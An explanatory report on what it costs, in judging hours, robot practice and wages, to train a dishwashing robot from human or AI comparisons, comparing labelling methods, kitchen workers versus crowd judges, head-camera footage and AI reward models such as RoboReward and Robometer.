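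The 109 people in the crowd experiment were unpaid acquaintances of the research team and its collaborators. They ranged in age from 18 to over 65, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree. The simulated robot had to open a sliding door, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. Participants watched a video of a successful attempt, then answered about 30 questions each, which took less than two minutes on average. In a repeat with four people and 1,670 answers, the robot did worse than with the full crowd. The researchers take this as a sign that variety among judges does no harm. But the full crowd also gave 60% more answers, so the result can't show that variety helped.

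The goal selector itself reduces the number of answers people need to give. In an older method, a person picks the situation to explore from, and the program doesn't generalise from the choice. HuGE needed about half as many answers, because its network can also estimate distances for situations nobody has judged.

For the real-robot tests, the researchers trained a LoCoBot, a small robot with an arm, from low-resolution camera images. It learned to move socks with about 130 answers over 20 hours of practice according to the main text, or 30 hours according to the appendix. It learned to draw a U with 150 answers over 6 hours. In both cases it started with five imperfect demonstrations. MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* says that the 109-person crowd supplied the data for these tests, but the paper's appendix says that one annotator gave all the answers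 for each task. The crowd trained only the simulated kitchen robot.

Still images work in HuGE because people are judging where things are. A photograph can show whether a plate is near the rack, but not how roughly the gripper put it there. The training treats any route to the goal as a success, including one that knocks every plate against the tap. A picture of a full rack is also a poor definition of clean dishes. HuGE could help a crowd teach a robot where the plates go, but teaching it to wash them properly and handle them gently would take another method.

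## How does the labelling compare with the work itself?

A kitchen pays for people's hours, and the same 5,500 comparisons could take one working day or about a month, depending on the length of the clips and the number of people who judge each pair. The robot's practice may take much longer than the judging, and somebody has to look after the robot throughout.

### The bill in 2017

Each experiment with human judges took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run at the upper end, with 5,000 comparisons, took about five hours of labelling, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Training took around a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU), which cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little. Halving it would have saved $18 of the $61 total, because the computing cost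 would have stayed the same.

The $36 covers only the judging. The program needed answers throughout a run that lasted about a day, so the contractors signed up for slots on a spreadsheet. They had instructions to wait a minute if the server ran out of clips. A restaurant would have to pay its judges for such gaps or find them something else to do. The sum also leaves out the researchers' time, including time spent writing the instructions.

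OpenAI's researchers spent less than four seconds per answer judging clips of the backflip, which saved them about an hour compared with writing the formula. The saving in money would be larger if a non-expert did the judging, since programmers usually earn more.

### The sum for a sink

The judging time for any job is

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{comparisons} \times \text{seconds per comparison} \times \text{judges per pair}}{3{,}600}$$

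The table below applies this to dishwashing as an illustration. It uses the 5,500 comparisons from the Atari games, since nobody knows how many a real dishwashing robot would need. It also assumes that a 15-second clip is long enough to show a robot soaping and rinsing a plate, and that the judge takes four seconds to answer after watching.

The pay comparison uses the US median wage for dishwashers, which O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 35-9021.00* lists as $16.19 an hour in 2024. The lowest-paid tenth earned $11.52 or less, and the highest-paid tenth earned $20 or more.

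| Assumption | Seconds per comparison | Hours of judging | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short clips, as in 2017, one judge | 4 | 6 | $99 |
| Two 15-second clips side by side, one judge | 19 | 29 | $470 |
| Two 15-second clips in turn, one judge | 34 | 52 | $841 |
| Two 15-second clips in turn, three judges | 34 | 156 | $2,523 |

The last row is equivalent to about four weeks of full-time dishwashing. An employer would pay somewhat more than the table shows, because the official wage figures exclude the cost of benefits, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains. The figures do include tips. In the same release, the median wage for all US occupations was $24.51 an hour in May 2025, so dishwashers are inexpensive to hire as judges by American standards.

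Real judges might work faster than this. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, people using the plain interface took around 12 seconds to compare a pair of clips of a simulated arm putting a can in a bin. At that speed, one judge would finish 5,500 pairs in about 18 hours. But a judge looking for a missed patch of grease may need to watch a clip twice.

The number of comparisons matters just as much. With 700, the figure for the 2017 simulated robots, the last row falls from 156 hours to 20. (The previous section explains why the counts differ so much.)

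### What checking costs

One recent project needed nearly as much checking as three judges per pair provide. *RobotAPO* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used human verdicts to train a video generator rather than a robot's policy. The generator produces a video of an arm doing a task, and a separate program works out from the video how a real arm should move. Generated videos often show impossible events, such as an object moving before the gripper touches it, so the researchers wanted 10,000 videos with a confirmed fault, each paired with a real recording of the same task done properly.

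The researchers generated 40,000 videos, had an AI model rank them, and had people review videos from the top of the ranking down. Two annotators labelled each reviewed video without seeing each other's answers, choosing among five kinds of fault, "no visible failure" and "uncertain". They agreed on 82% of these videos, and a panel decided the remaining 2,356.

The annotators judged 12,935 videos to find 10,000 good enough to keep. They gave two verdicts per video, or 25,870 in total, and the panel made another 2,356 decisions. Even if each panel decision counts as one judgement, that is about 2.8 judgements per example in the final set. At that ratio, the 52 hours at the sink would become 147.

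A real robot arm completed 65% of 51 trials with the finished generator, against 33% with the generator from before this training. Part of the gain came from extra faulty examples that the program constructed for itself, since success was 49% without them. These tests don't measure how much the second annotator contributed, because every version used labels that had been through the same checks.

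A reward model might learn more if the judges spent those hours on new pairs. As the previous section showed, an answer from a judge who is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information. If such judges make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three on the same pair carries at most 0.37 bits, while three answers about different pairs carry up to 0.57 bits. This assumes that the new pairs are as informative as the first, and that the program stores only the winner of a vote, not the margin.

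So a kitchen could reasonably use one judge for most pairs and three for a sample, to see how often judges disagree. If three people judged a tenth of the 5,500 pairs and one person judged the rest, the labelling would take 62 hours in total, compared with 156 if three people judged every pair.

### One robot or a thousand

The judging is worthwhile only if it saves more hours than it takes. Its break-even point is

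$$\text{weeks} = \frac{\text{hours of judging}}{\text{robots} \times (\text{washing hours saved} - \text{hours of help})}$$

where the hours saved and the hours of help are weekly figures for each robot. Help means everything people do because the robot is there, such as freeing a jammed gripper or rewashing a greasy plate.

In the best case, a single robot saves people 40 hours of washing a week and needs no help, so it makes up for 156 hours of judging in about four weeks. If it saves only 20 hours a week and needs 10 hours of help, this takes 16 weeks. A robot that needs as many hours of help as it saves never makes up for the judging, however little time the judging took.

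This makes reliability more important than the price of a comparison. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang's report for CNN, quotes Alexander Verl of the International Federation of Robotics as saying that robots usually succeed at folding T-shirts 70% or 80% of the time. In controlled places such as factories, he says, humanoid robots complete their tasks 99.9% of the time. A dishwashing robot with a 75% success rate would leave 250 of every 1,000 plates for somebody to find and wash again, compared with one plate at 99.9%.

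If a thousand robots can use the same labels, the 156 hours of judging come to about nine minutes per robot, or $2.52 in wages. If the labelling has to start from nothing in each of a thousand kitchens, it takes about 156,000 hours, or 75 years of full-time work for one person.

Real kitchens probably fall somewhere between. They could share comparisons about what is common to all sinks, such as not breaking plates, and each add some about their own crockery and standards. If each kitchen adds 200, with one judge spending 34 seconds on each pair, its judging takes just under two hours and costs about $31. Across a thousand kitchens, the shared and local judging together would take about 2,050 hours, or one full-time year instead of 75. Over 90% of those hours would be local, so the total would depend much more on the number of local comparisons each kitchen needs than on the size of the shared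 set.

The formula leaves out what the robot costs to buy and run, which could easily exceed the cost of the judging. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a researcher critical of the industry and the head of a company that sells training footage to it both expect robots to cost more than human workers in India.

### The robot's own hours

The 5,500 pairs contain 11,000 clips of 15 seconds, or about 46 hours of footage. In the 2017 work, people judged less than 1% of what the program did. If the 46 hours were 1% of a dishwashing robot's experience, the robot would have to practise for about 4,600 hours. That would take one robot 191 days, running day and night, or twenty robots training the same policy nearly ten days.

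Someone would have to bring the dirty plates, sweep up the broken ones and restart the arm when it got stuck. If one person could mind ten robots at once, 4,600 hours of practice would take 460 hours of minding, about three times as long as the judging with three judges per pair. With one person per robot, the minding would take about thirty times as long as the judging.

The Atari programs avoided this because video games need no tidying up and could run faster than real time. Christiano and colleagues trained each program for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Training took around a day, with 16 copies of the game running in parallel. The simulator also produced the 70 hours of experience used for the backflip much faster than a real robot could have.

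A simulated sink would have the same advantage if it behaved enough like a real one. Water, suds and grease are hard to simulate, and a policy that relies on the simulator's errors may fail on real plates. Yang reports that simulation is cheaper than steering robots by remote control, but generally works less well for handling objects, such as picking up a glass. It might be sensible to practise reaching and racking in simulation and use the real sink only for scrubbing and rinsing.

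The robot also needs less practice if it starts with a pretrained policy and can already pick up and move plates. The 1% figure comes from programs that began by moving at random, and most of what such a program does at first isn't worth judging. A pretrained robot would produce useful clips sooner. If people judged a tenth of its practice, the 46 hours of footage would come from 460 hours of practice, or about 19 days of continuous running. The real arm that learned to move socks in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* practised for only 20 or 30 hours, though moving a sock is a much smaller task.

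At the other extreme, the KAIST method needed no further practice, but it moved the human hours from judging to demonstrating.

### Correcting the arm by hand

*Behavioral Learning of Dish Rinsing and Scrubbing based on Interruptive Direct Teaching* (Wakabayashi, Kawaharazuka and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the University of Tokyo taught a two-armed robot to wash dishes by physically guiding it. The robot held a dish in one hand and a sponge in the other. The researchers' program measured the dish and calculated a rough scrubbing or rinsing motion. While the robot carried it out, a person stood by and took hold of an arm whenever something was going wrong. During rinsing, the person might tilt the plate to stop it splashing or move it to wet a missed corner. During scrubbing, they stepped in when the sponge wasn't pressing on the dish or the dish was about to fall.

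The method learns from when the person intervenes as well as from how they move the arm:

1. The program marks each moment 1 if the person is guiding the arm and 0 if not. It detects this automatically from sudden changes in the load on the robot's joints.
2. A neural network learns to predict what will happen next, including how likely it is that the robot will need help.
3. After training, the program adjusts each movement to bring the sponge towards the visible dirt, keep the dish steady and lower the predicted need for help.
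4. If the predicted need for help still reaches 0.8, the robot puts the dish down in the sink and starts again.

The team first tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to cross a maze without touching a moving obstacle. When the program adjusted the agent's movements only to steer it toward the goal, the agent avoided the obstacle 62% of the time. That rate rose to 90% when the program also tried to lower the predicted need for help, although the agent then took 74 steps on average instead of 48.

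The dishwashing robot was trained on 90 trials, ten with each of nine items. After training, it scrubbed and rinsed seven items it hadn't trained on, including plates, bowls and a fork, but it sometimes let a dish slip and fall. Its runs lasted at most about two minutes per dish, judging from the number of steps and the rate at which the robot recorded them. If the training trials were equally long, all 90 would take about three hours, plus setup time for each dish.

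The teacher needed only three hours, a small fraction of the 52 in the illustration, because the programmers had already done much of the work. They supplied the rough motion, programmed a fixed movement for the hand that works the tap, and wrote the code that finds dirt by its colour, so the robot did not have to learn washing from scratch.

Guiding also provides information that a video lacks. The network received readings of the load on the joints, and the researchers say the robot learned to scrub with moderate force without anyone specifying how much. The program ignored these readings while a person was holding the arm, since they would have reflected the person's push as well as the dish. But the teacher has to stand within reach of the robot and can teach only one robot at a time. The robot also needs joints that give way when pushed. Wakabayashi and colleagues relied on such joints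 and say the method would be difficult to apply to a stiffer, more precisely controlled arm.

Comparisons are more convenient because judges can make them from anywhere and at any hour. But if a kitchen has a suitable robot and a programmer to prepare the motions, guiding the robot for an afternoon is probably the cheaper way to get it started.

### Steering and filming

Steering a robot by remote control, or teleoperation, keeps the person at a safe distance. In NDTV Profit's *How AI Companies Hiring Small Town Workers To Train Robots*, the founder of Micro1, a US company that collects training data, describes people using controllers to make robots pick up a cup or prepare tea. The AI learns from recordings of both failed and successful attempts. These recordings show exactly how the robot's joints moved, so no program has to convert human hand movements into gripper movements. However,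 each hour of recording takes an hour of a person's time and ties up an expensive robot for that hour.

In the newer alternative, which needs no robot, people strap a camera or phone to their heads and film their hands as they do chores. According to Yang, the industry began to embrace this footage at the end of 2025 because a firm pays only for the camera and wages of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. Micro1 has about 4,000 people filming in 71 countries, who are each expected to send at least 10 hours of video a week. Together they send more than 160,000 hours a month.

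Pay varies more widely than the usual range. Davis (2025), in *AI Companies Will Pay to Watch You Cook and Clean. Here's Why*, found an American advert offering up to $20 an hour and reports rates of up to $50 at Micro1. In southern India, Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, met a woman who films her housework for two or three hours a day and earns about $120 a month. If she films every day, that is $1.30 to $2 an hour.

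The founder of Objectways, an Indian company that collects the footage, told Yang that only about half of what contractors submit is usable. If a firm pays for all of it, an hour of usable video costs about twice the hourly wage. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to train AI robots how to act human* (2025) shows why so much is rejected. At Objectways, a worker folding towels had to take each one from a basket with his right hand, shake it with both, fold it three times and put it in the left corner of the desk. If he missed a step or took more than a minute, he started over. He said the team sometimes had to delete 150 or 200 videos because of small errors.

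The videos still need labelling after they are filmed. The same workers draw boxes around the parts that matter and mark which way the arm moved and what kind of gesture it made.

Training on video also takes far more hours than anything in preference-based training. According to Yang, Nvidia reported in February 2026 that adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to a robot's training had improved its success by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and unscrewing bottle caps. The video is over a hundred times as long as the 156 hours of judging in the illustration, although it was used for several tasks and could be used for more. A Micro1 executive thinks robots will need "probably billions of hours", and one billion would take the company more than 500 years at its present rate.

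A restaurant would need far less footage than that for one sink. A worker who wears a camera through an ordinary shift produces eight hours of it without extra work, whereas every hour spent judging is an hour away from the dishes. But the footage shows human hands washing plates properly, never the gripper missing the rim, so somebody still has to tell the robot which of its own attempts are better. Footage could shorten the robot's clumsy first weeks, and comparisons could then correct the remaining mistakes.

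Recording people at their usual jobs adds no work for them, but they may not be paid for the footage. NPR interviewed Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in an Indian textile factory for $90 a month and had worn a camera at work three times. She learned from the reporter that the recordings were for training robots to do her job. A co-founder of the Aapti Institute, which studies how technology affects people, called the practice "exploitation of labor". Judgements are harder to collect without people's knowledge, because anyone who spends hours choosing between clips of a robot washing plates can see that they are teaching it.

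## Would dishwashing workers judge a dishwashing robot better?

Dishwashing workers would probably judge a dishwashing robot better on some points, but no published study appears to have asked them, or any other kitchen workers, to judge clips of a robot washing up. OpenAI introduced the method with a backflip, which people can judge without knowing any trade. The nearest evidence comes from people who taught robots other jobs, checked written descriptions of what robots were doing, or guessed a robot's abilities from a video.

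### Knowing the job and knowing the robot

To judge a dishwashing clip well, a person needs to know what good washing-up looks like and what bad washing-up leads to later. They also need to know what the robot can sense and do, and how it might behave after more training. Someone who has washed dishes for ten years may know plenty about the job and nothing about robots, and the reverse may be true of a robotics engineer.

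These examples of job knowledge are plausible guesses, since nobody has measured them.

| In the clip | What an experienced worker would probably notice, and an engineer might miss |
|---|---|
| The robot racks a platter in front of some bowls | The spray won't reach the bowls, so someone will have to wash them again |
| It racks wine glasses so that they touch | They may chip when someone lifts the rack |
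| It gives a fork a quick rinse | Dried egg stays between the prongs |
| It scrubs a burnt pan for five minutes at the height of dinner | The pan could soak until closing, and the kitchen is running out of plates |

Most of these problems cause trouble only after the clip ends, so job knowledge should help most when people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues think they do. It should help less with clips of one or two seconds, which are too short to show a robot choosing the wrong thing to wash.

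An engineer might notice that steam has fogged the camera, or that the robot placed a dish neatly only by luck. Knowing how the robot works can also explain a failure. Axios' *A robotic dish-scrubber for commercial kitchens* (2019) described a machine that could handle only plates and bowls specially made with magnetic inserts. Someone who didn't know about the magnets might watch it drop an ordinary plate and conclude that it should grip harder. Neither the worker nor the engineer can see bacteria, a film of detergent or the force of a grip.

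Having the job doesn't guarantee experience, either. Axios reported that the average tenure of dishwashing staff was under a month and a half. If that is still roughly true, a study that recruited by job title alone would get many people who had just started.

### Workers as teachers

Researchers and companies often teach robots a trade's tasks without involving its workers. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) taught a robot supermarket-checkout tasks using feedback from people it calls "non-expert users". Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who isn't a barista but can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. Sky News Arabia's *كيف يتعلم الروبوت غسيل الأطباق؟* ("How does a robot learn to wash dishes?") reports that people in China wearing motion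 sensors may wash dishes or wipe tables up to 200 times a day. The work attracts unemployed people and young people who want flexible hours. They may be suitable for recording how an arm moves, but someone who has never worked a dinner rush may not know what the robot should wash first.

*Versatile Demonstration Interface* (2024) had nine manufacturing experts try three ways of demonstrating a task to a robot. Eight of them had a formal manufacturing background, with an average of 15 years' experience. They filled in questionnaires about workload, usability and which way they preferred. Their answers show what experienced workers thought of the teaching methods, but not whether experience made them better teachers than newcomers.

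Robot knowledge, at least, seems teachable. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) coached novices using machine teaching, the study of which examples help a learner most. Their teaching improved by an average of 79%, measured by how accurately the robot learned the skill, and by 64% on skills the coaching hadn't covered. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) also found better teaching on new tasks, and the robots' learning improved most on long ones.

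In these two studies people gave demonstrations, so the coaching might not improve comparisons. If it does, that would favour dishwashing workers, who could learn something about robots in an afternoon. They might also learn it on the job. In *LEADOR* (2021), a method for designing social robots, experts such as therapists and shop owners teach a robot in the place where it will work. As they teach, they get a sense of how it behaves, and continue until they trust it to act alone.

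### What people infer from a robot video

People who get no coaching are poor at working out what a robot can do. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) showed 12 videos each to 9,341 adults in six countries and found this among those who saw the videos without any explanation.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Is the video real or computer-generated? | 62.0% |
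| Is a person steering the robot by remote control? | 52.4% |
| Can the robot do this only in a lab, or also in the real world? | 46.1% |
| Which of three increasingly difficult tasks can it do? | 27.9% |

People could barely tell when someone was steering. They thought someone was steering in 65% of the videos where this was true and in 55% of those where it wasn't. Nakajima stresses the 35% of answers to the last question that overestimated the robot, but another 37% were wrong in some other way, presumably mostly by underestimating it.

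The robot arm that unwrapped a sweet in two of the videos couldn't yet load and unload a dishwasher, the hardest task on the list. Another robot may be able to. Futurism's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well* describes a humanoid robot that does both in a four-minute run, without human help according to its maker, Figure. A judge who had washed dishes for years wouldn't know from that experience which of these robots could do the job.

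Some participants saw captions explaining how each video was made. The captions raised correct answers by only 2.9 percentage points on remote control and 1.2 points on the three tasks, and the gain on the tasks was no longer detectable in later videos without captions. A list of the robot's limits might help more. But judges would probably need frequent reminders, and Dandekar and colleagues warn that people may need technical expertise to understand such information.

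Nakajima also surveyed 107 roboticists, each with at least ten years' experience, but only about what such videos should disclose. They didn't take the test, so the study can't show whether experts would have done better than the public.

Job knowledge may not protect people from wrong beliefs about a robot. Dandekar and colleagues chose driving for their study because many people already have strong intuitions about its rules and trade-offs. Even so, the videos participants watched beforehand affected their choices.

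### Stricter judges

Experience may also make people stricter. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, Lu and Pan (2026) had an AI model describe recordings of a two-armed robot doing 29 tasks, such as folding clothes and wiping a floor. A separate program divided each recording into stages. Nine reviewers then marked the descriptions and divisions "Fair", "Not fair" or "Cannot judge".

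| Reviewers | Descriptions accepted | Time divisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 with experience of annotation | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| 6 without | 82.4% | 92.5% |

Lu and Pan think expertise made the experienced reviewers look more closely. That is possible, but one unusually strict person could also explain the difference. If two of the three had accepted 82.4% of the descriptions, like the average newcomer, and the third had accepted 68.3%, their average would still have been 77.7%. The reviewers also saw different sets of recordings, and there was no independent answer key, so stricter reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate.

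The study looked at experience of labelling data, and seven of the nine reviewers regularly worked with robots, so it provides little evidence about job knowledge. It does suggest a problem for a kitchen that uses both dishwashing workers and crowd workers as judges, because the two groups may mean different things by "acceptable". Asking for comparisons partly avoids this, since a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which of two plates is cleaner.

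### When the judges want different things

People who fully understand both clips may still choose differently. In both clips of this invented pair, the robot washes the same twenty plates during the dinner rush.

In clip A, the robot dries each plate with a towel and has all twenty stacked in five minutes. To reach the towel, its arm swings across the space where the worker stands. In clip B, the robot lets the plates dry in a rack. This takes fifteen minutes and leaves water marks, but the arm stays on its own side of the sink.

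| Judge | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A | The kitchen gets its plates back ten minutes sooner |
| Diner | A | The plate shines |
| Health inspector | B | A damp towel can carry bacteria from one plate to the next |
| Worker | B | The arm stays out of the way |

The diner might switch to B after learning about the towel, but the employer and the worker could still disagree even if they knew everything about both clips.

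Voting is a bad way to settle such a disagreement. The inspector enforces a minimum standard, so a kitchen should rule out anything that fails it before asking anyone about speed. Workers should be able to rule out movements that might hit them. The employer, who may lose customers over a bad decision, can reasonably decide the rest, such as how much time to spend avoiding water marks.

Some objections can't be expressed by choosing between clips. In focus groups for *How To Build a Better Robot . . . For Quick-Service Restaurants*, diners worried about cleanliness and food safety, but also about how restaurant robots would affect society. For *Working with service robots in the dining room*, Mejia, Crandell and colleagues interviewed 42 restaurant and food-service workers whose employers had required them to use service robots. According to University of Central Florida's *Co-Working with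 Machines*, the robots reduced physical strain but also caused frustration, resentment and fear of displacement.

A kitchen could ask for a separate comparison of how easy the robot is to work beside, as Torne and colleagues do for speed and care. The people who share the sink with the robot are clearly the right judges of that, even if they know little about robotics.

### Training a replacement

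A dishwasher who improves a dishwashing robot may be helping to eliminate their own job. Dar reports in *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* that Indian factory workers who wear head cameras to train robots already fear that companies will stop needing them. A study of more than 620 lodging and food-service employees, described by Washington State University, found that fear of losing work to robots increased job insecurity, stress and the intention to quit. The effect was stronger among people who had worked with robots. Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* covers a partial strike in 2026 over plans to put humanoid robots in factories, though the union was also in dispute over pay.

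None of this shows that workers give robots bad answers on purpose. The closest evidence on incentives comes from football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) gave randomly chosen firms a cutting technology that wasted less material. Nearly all the firms stood to gain, but few had adopted it after 15 months. Atkin and colleagues suspected workers' pay was an important reason. Cutters typically earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing from reducing waste. The new technology also slowed them down, at least at first.

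The team then offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings if they showed the owner that they could use it. Adoption rose significantly. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that employers may need to share the benefits of new technologies with workers if they want truthful information about them. A robot that might take someone's job is a bigger threat than a tool that slows them down, so a one-off payment might not be enough to get truthful judgements from dishwashing workers.

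The incentive to mislead is weaker in some kitchens. A dishwasher who expects to leave within weeks has little to fear from a robot that arrives next year, but also little reason to judge carefully. Akaike (2026), in *Japanese AI-trained robots used to replicate confectioners’ abilities amid labour shortage*, describes a trade that lacks successors. A confectioner in that position might well want the robot to learn properly. Pride in the work may matter too. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, notes that waste collection is a low-status job but many collectors take pride in it.

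Deliberate sabotage may also do less harm than indifference, if the kitchen tests each judge on pairs of clips where the cleaner dishes are already known. If a judge picks the worse clip nine times out of ten, the program can reverse the answers, making them as useful as those of a judge who picks the better clip nine times out of ten, but it can't recover any information from a judge who has stopped caring and presses keys at random.

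### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test all this at one sink:

1. A robot washes several hundred plates, glasses and pans while cameras record complete attempts. Some of its policies are deliberately clumsy, because breakages would otherwise be too rare to study.
2. Laboratory staff who haven't seen the recordings test every item for bacteria, food and detergent. They also check for chips and cracks after someone has lifted and emptied the racks.
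3. The researchers choose 100 pairs of attempts at washing similar items with similar dirt. In each pair, one attempt turned out clearly cleaner or caused less damage.
4. Thirty dishwashers with at least a year's experience, thirty crowd workers and thirty robotics engineers judge all 100 pairs. They can also answer "tie" or "can't tell".

Thirty people per group should be enough to detect a fairly small difference. Suppose dishwashers pick the better attempt 75% of the time and engineers 70%, and that skill within each group has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On these 100 pairs, the 5-point gap between the groups would be nearly three times its standard error.

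The researchers should score cleanliness and breakage separately. Dishwashing workers seem likely to do best at judging breakage, because they know what happens to badly racked glasses. Their advantage in judging cleanliness may be smaller, since much of what the laboratory finds won't be visible to anyone.

To separate the two kinds of knowledge, a random half of each group would first get a briefing on what the robot can and can't do. Half of the crowd workers and engineers would also get a one-page checklist written by experienced dishwashers. This should teach them more about the job than the 2017 contractors learned about each Atari game from five minutes of play. If the checklist closes the gap, a restaurant needs its dishwashers to write the criteria, but anyone can judge the clips. If it doesn't, the skill is probably hard to put into words, and the dishwashers should judge the clips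 themselves. Offering a random half of the dishwashers a bonus for accuracy would show whether incentives change their answers.

Finally, the researchers would train a separate policy on each group's comparisons and count the dishes each policy leaves dirty or breaks. They would need this step because Metcalf and colleagues found on the running task that the share of answers matching a key can be a poor predictor of how well those answers train a robot.

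## Can AI judges replace human ones?

An AI judge watches the clips and gives the comparison or score a person would otherwise give. It can work through the night, which is useful because judgements are needed throughout training. As of 2026, AI judges have trained real robot arms to do simple jobs, in one case with results close to those from a human judge. But they also make mistakes that almost any person would notice, such as giving full marks for opening a drawer that stayed shut.

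### How a model answers the question

Most AI judges are vision-language models, neural networks that have learned from large collections of images and text and can answer written questions about pictures. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used two that are now several generations old, Google's Gemini-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V, to train simulated robots without any human comparisons. A person only had to describe the goal, for example "to open the drawer". The program then repeated five steps:

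1. The robot practises, and the program saves images of what happens.
2. The program picks two images at random and sends them to the model with the goal. It asks what each image shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
3. The program sends the model's written analysis back to it and asks for a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if there is no difference or the analysis is unsure.
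4. The program discards the −1 answers and fits a reward model to the rest, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. The reward model rescores all the robot's past experience, and the policy trains on the new scores.

Asking for the analysis and the number in one request gave worse results on three of the four tasks where the team tried it. Step 4 also treats a tie like a "can't tell", so it loses the information in ties, which the 2017 method kept.

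The seven tasks included folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling it. On six of them, the robot learned at least as well from the AI judge's answers as from those of a synthetic labeller that knew the true scoring formula. The exception was cloth folding, for which a usage limit on GPT-4V allowed only 500 questions. The limit for the other tasks was 10,000 to 20,000 questions, far more than the 5,500 that people answered for an Atari game in 2017.

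The team also asked the same models to score single images from 0 to 1, and this worked worse on every task. Most of the scores for the drawer task were probably 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. These results are direct evidence that comparisons work better than scores for AI judges. The 2017 paper had no direct evidence of this for people.

These tests were easier than working at a real sink. The AI judge saw only still images, which don't show rough handling. In three tasks, the researchers started the gripper close to the object and made the robot invisible in the images so the model could focus on the object. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applied the same questions to images from an existing dataset, so the robot didn't have to practise while the AI judge worked.

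### Training a model to judge robots

More recent projects train models specifically to judge robots. The main difficulty is that public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on successes can't learn to recognize failure.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turned videos of successful attempts into examples of failure by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a plate in the rack deserves 5 out of 5 for "put the plate in the rack", but perhaps 2 for "put the plate in the cupboard". The team also cut videos short so that they showed the job only partly done. AI models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. Together with real attempts that people had scored, this gave 45,072 training examples. When the team trained the smaller of its two models without the manufactured failures, the model's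 average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. Their program creates comparisons from these recordings without asking anyone:

- A successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task.
- A recording that matches the instruction beats a recording of a different task.
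- A video played forwards beats a version that partly runs backwards, so that the plate comes out of the rack again.

The model also learns to estimate how much of the job is done at each moment. For a successful demonstration, the correct answer is the fraction of the video that has elapsed.

The team tested the model on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which had appeared in its training data or its rivals'. Kendall's tau measured how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, with 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one. A model that had learned only from progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Without ties, 0.64 would mean the model put 82% of pairs in the right order. The better version of RoboReward scored 0.50.

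Newer models keep appearing. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites two more from this year, VLM-AR3L and Dream2Reward.

### Results on real arms

Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with either a person or an AI judge rating each attempt. The person marked each attempt only as a success or a failure, while the AI judges scored it from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

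| Who scored the training attempts | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, chance could explain the gap between the person and RoboReward on either task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, was much less useful as a judge, although Google has since released newer models.

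In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, using Robometer as the judge raised a robot arm's success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training. With the smaller version of RoboReward, the arm reached 55%. On a two-stage task, the arm reached 70% with Robometer but stayed at its original 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, so training reinforced that mistake. The comparison didn't include a human judge, so it can't show how close Robometer comes to one.

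People still had to put the objects back after each attempt, which limits how much work an AI judge can save. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the arm made at least 86 attempts per task, based on the total number of steps and the maximum length of an attempt. Whoever reset the scene could have judged each one with a "yes" or "no" with almost no extra effort. At a sink, an AI judge would reduce the hours in the workload formula, but not the hours spent minding the robot.

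### How AI judges go wrong

Lee and colleagues give three examples of scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper had missed the handle and the drawer was still closed, but only 2 when the robot had opened the drawer. It also gave 5 when the gripper was holding the monkey above the towel instead of putting it down.

An AI judge with a low average error can still be much less accurate on some tasks than on others. GPT-5's average error was 0.81 points, but it ranged from 0.28 on one collection of recordings to 1.37 on another. The larger version of RoboReward had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.67, yet its error was 1.39 on recordings of two arms handling a towel. On a test of spotting failures, Robometer scored 0.94 for moving a banana but only 0.58 for folding a towel. A perfect score is 1, and both missed failures and false alarms lower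 it. A restaurant would therefore need to test an AI judge on recordings of its own robot working at the sink.

Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer can't detect contact force or an unstable grip until the effects become visible. It may also miss rare kinds of failure and, in long tasks, fail to account for important earlier events, such as the robot using soap.

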